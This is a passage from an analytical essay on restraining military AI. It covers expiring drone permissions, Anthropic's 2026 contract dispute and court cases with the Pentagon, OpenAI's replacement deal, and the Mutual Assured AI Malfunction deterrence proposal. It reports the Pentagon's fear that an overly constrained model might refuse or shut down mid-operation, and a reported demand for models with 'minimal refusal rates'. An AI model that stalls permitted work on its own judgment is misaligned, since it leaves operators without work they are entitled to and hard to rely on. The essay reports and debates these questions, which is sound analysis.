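A limit on return fire also assumes that machines can tell how much fire they have received and from whom. A simpler safeguard is permission that expires. A drone could stop attacking after an hour unless someone renewed its orders, which would work even if jamming blocked a recall signal. Commanders would be tempted to extend the limit to a day, though, because drones that stop attacking when jammed lose much of the advantage that made armies want autonomy.

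### What AI companies refuse to sell

Armed forces buy most of their frontier AI from private companies, which can set conditions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 contracts under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build military prototypes for up to $200 million each. Anthropic forbade the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

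Those two prohibitions led to the dispute of 2026. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused two days later. Supply-chain designations under two laws followed, and Anthropic challenged both in court.

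The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but not force all military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

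On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

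By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, including everything in Maven, and expected to finish that month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department would now use several. Anthropic's refusal kept its product out of some uses, at a cost the company puts in the billions of dollars, but it also led the Pentagon to make future refusals easier to ignore.

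OpenAI's replacement deal shows how much depends on the wording of a limit. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, and forbids the model to direct such weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules of early 2026 even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent and standard contract law that it does not.

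The way OpenAI supplies the model gives it better protection. The model runs in the cloud with OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract rules out. This should keep its models out of a drone that has lost its radio link, although a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that has one. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no way to control its models after deployment in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That addressed the fear that it might disable them in wartime, but it also means Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing its own prohibitions. A supplier that can enforce its limits has the power over military operations that the Pentagon objects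 to.

The Pentagon has also asked for models that refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document required "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no current contract contains it. According to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the requirement.

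Older cases suggest that a refusal seldom stops a military programme. Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after staff protests in 2018, and other companies took over the work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Chinese robot maker Unitree and five other firms promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later, the Chinese army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles, which observers identified as Unitree models. Unitree said it did not sell to the army, but anyone can buy its robots and mount guns on them.

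A military needs only one willing supplier, so the limits companies set on military use of their AI hold only if every capable company adopts them or the law requires them to. These limits could help negotiators, because companies have had to work out which military uses they can define in a contract and which limits their software can enforce. These limits restrain the United States more than China, where a company has far less freedom to refuse the army in public or sue the government afterwards.

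### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher kind of restraint. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres. Since each state could expect this, none would have much reason to try. The three authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the superpowers' position.

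It needs no signature, only a belief that the rival would act. Suppose a rival detects a secret bid for superintelligence in time with probability d and, if it does, stops the project with probability s. Suppose also that a project stopped in this way leaves its owner with nothing. In the original matrix, racing alone is then worth 5(1 − ds), which is less than the 3 points from joint restraint if

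ds > 40%

A 65% chance each of detection and successful sabotage would be enough. But if a government values racing alone at 20 points, the product of the two probabilities must exceed 85%, so detection and sabotage would each have to work more than nine times in ten. The threat must be more reliable when the prize is larger, though a state that thinks it is about to lose everything is also more likely to carry the threat out.

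Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than this scheme, because a nuclear attack is obvious and the victim retaliates after it. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and much of it happens inside software, so no obvious event marks the day a model becomes decisive. A government would have to attack first, on uncertain intelligence, against a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its rival might reasonably doubt that it would. Small acts of sabotage are a more credible threat because the attacker can deny them, but they may only delay a project whose owners keep copies of their work.

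The threat could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman see the temptation to attack a leading rival as one of the main dangers of a race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use that temptation to discourage one. A spy who breaks into a data centre to watch a training run looks much like a saboteur preparing to ruin it. If the Pentagon runs its targeting software in the same buildings as its most advanced research, an attack on the research could also disable that software, and American commanders might take the attack for the opening move of a war over Taiwan.

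The threat of sabotage applies only to projects that need large data centres, so it would not limit drones or existing targeting software. It might restrain work on frontier models for a while without a treaty, if both governments watched each other closely and neither thought it could win in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make this deterrence safer by having governments explain in advance what they would attack, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections that could show that an alarm was false. The first two steps are possible without an agreement, but inspections would require one because each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or their software, into its most secret laboratories.
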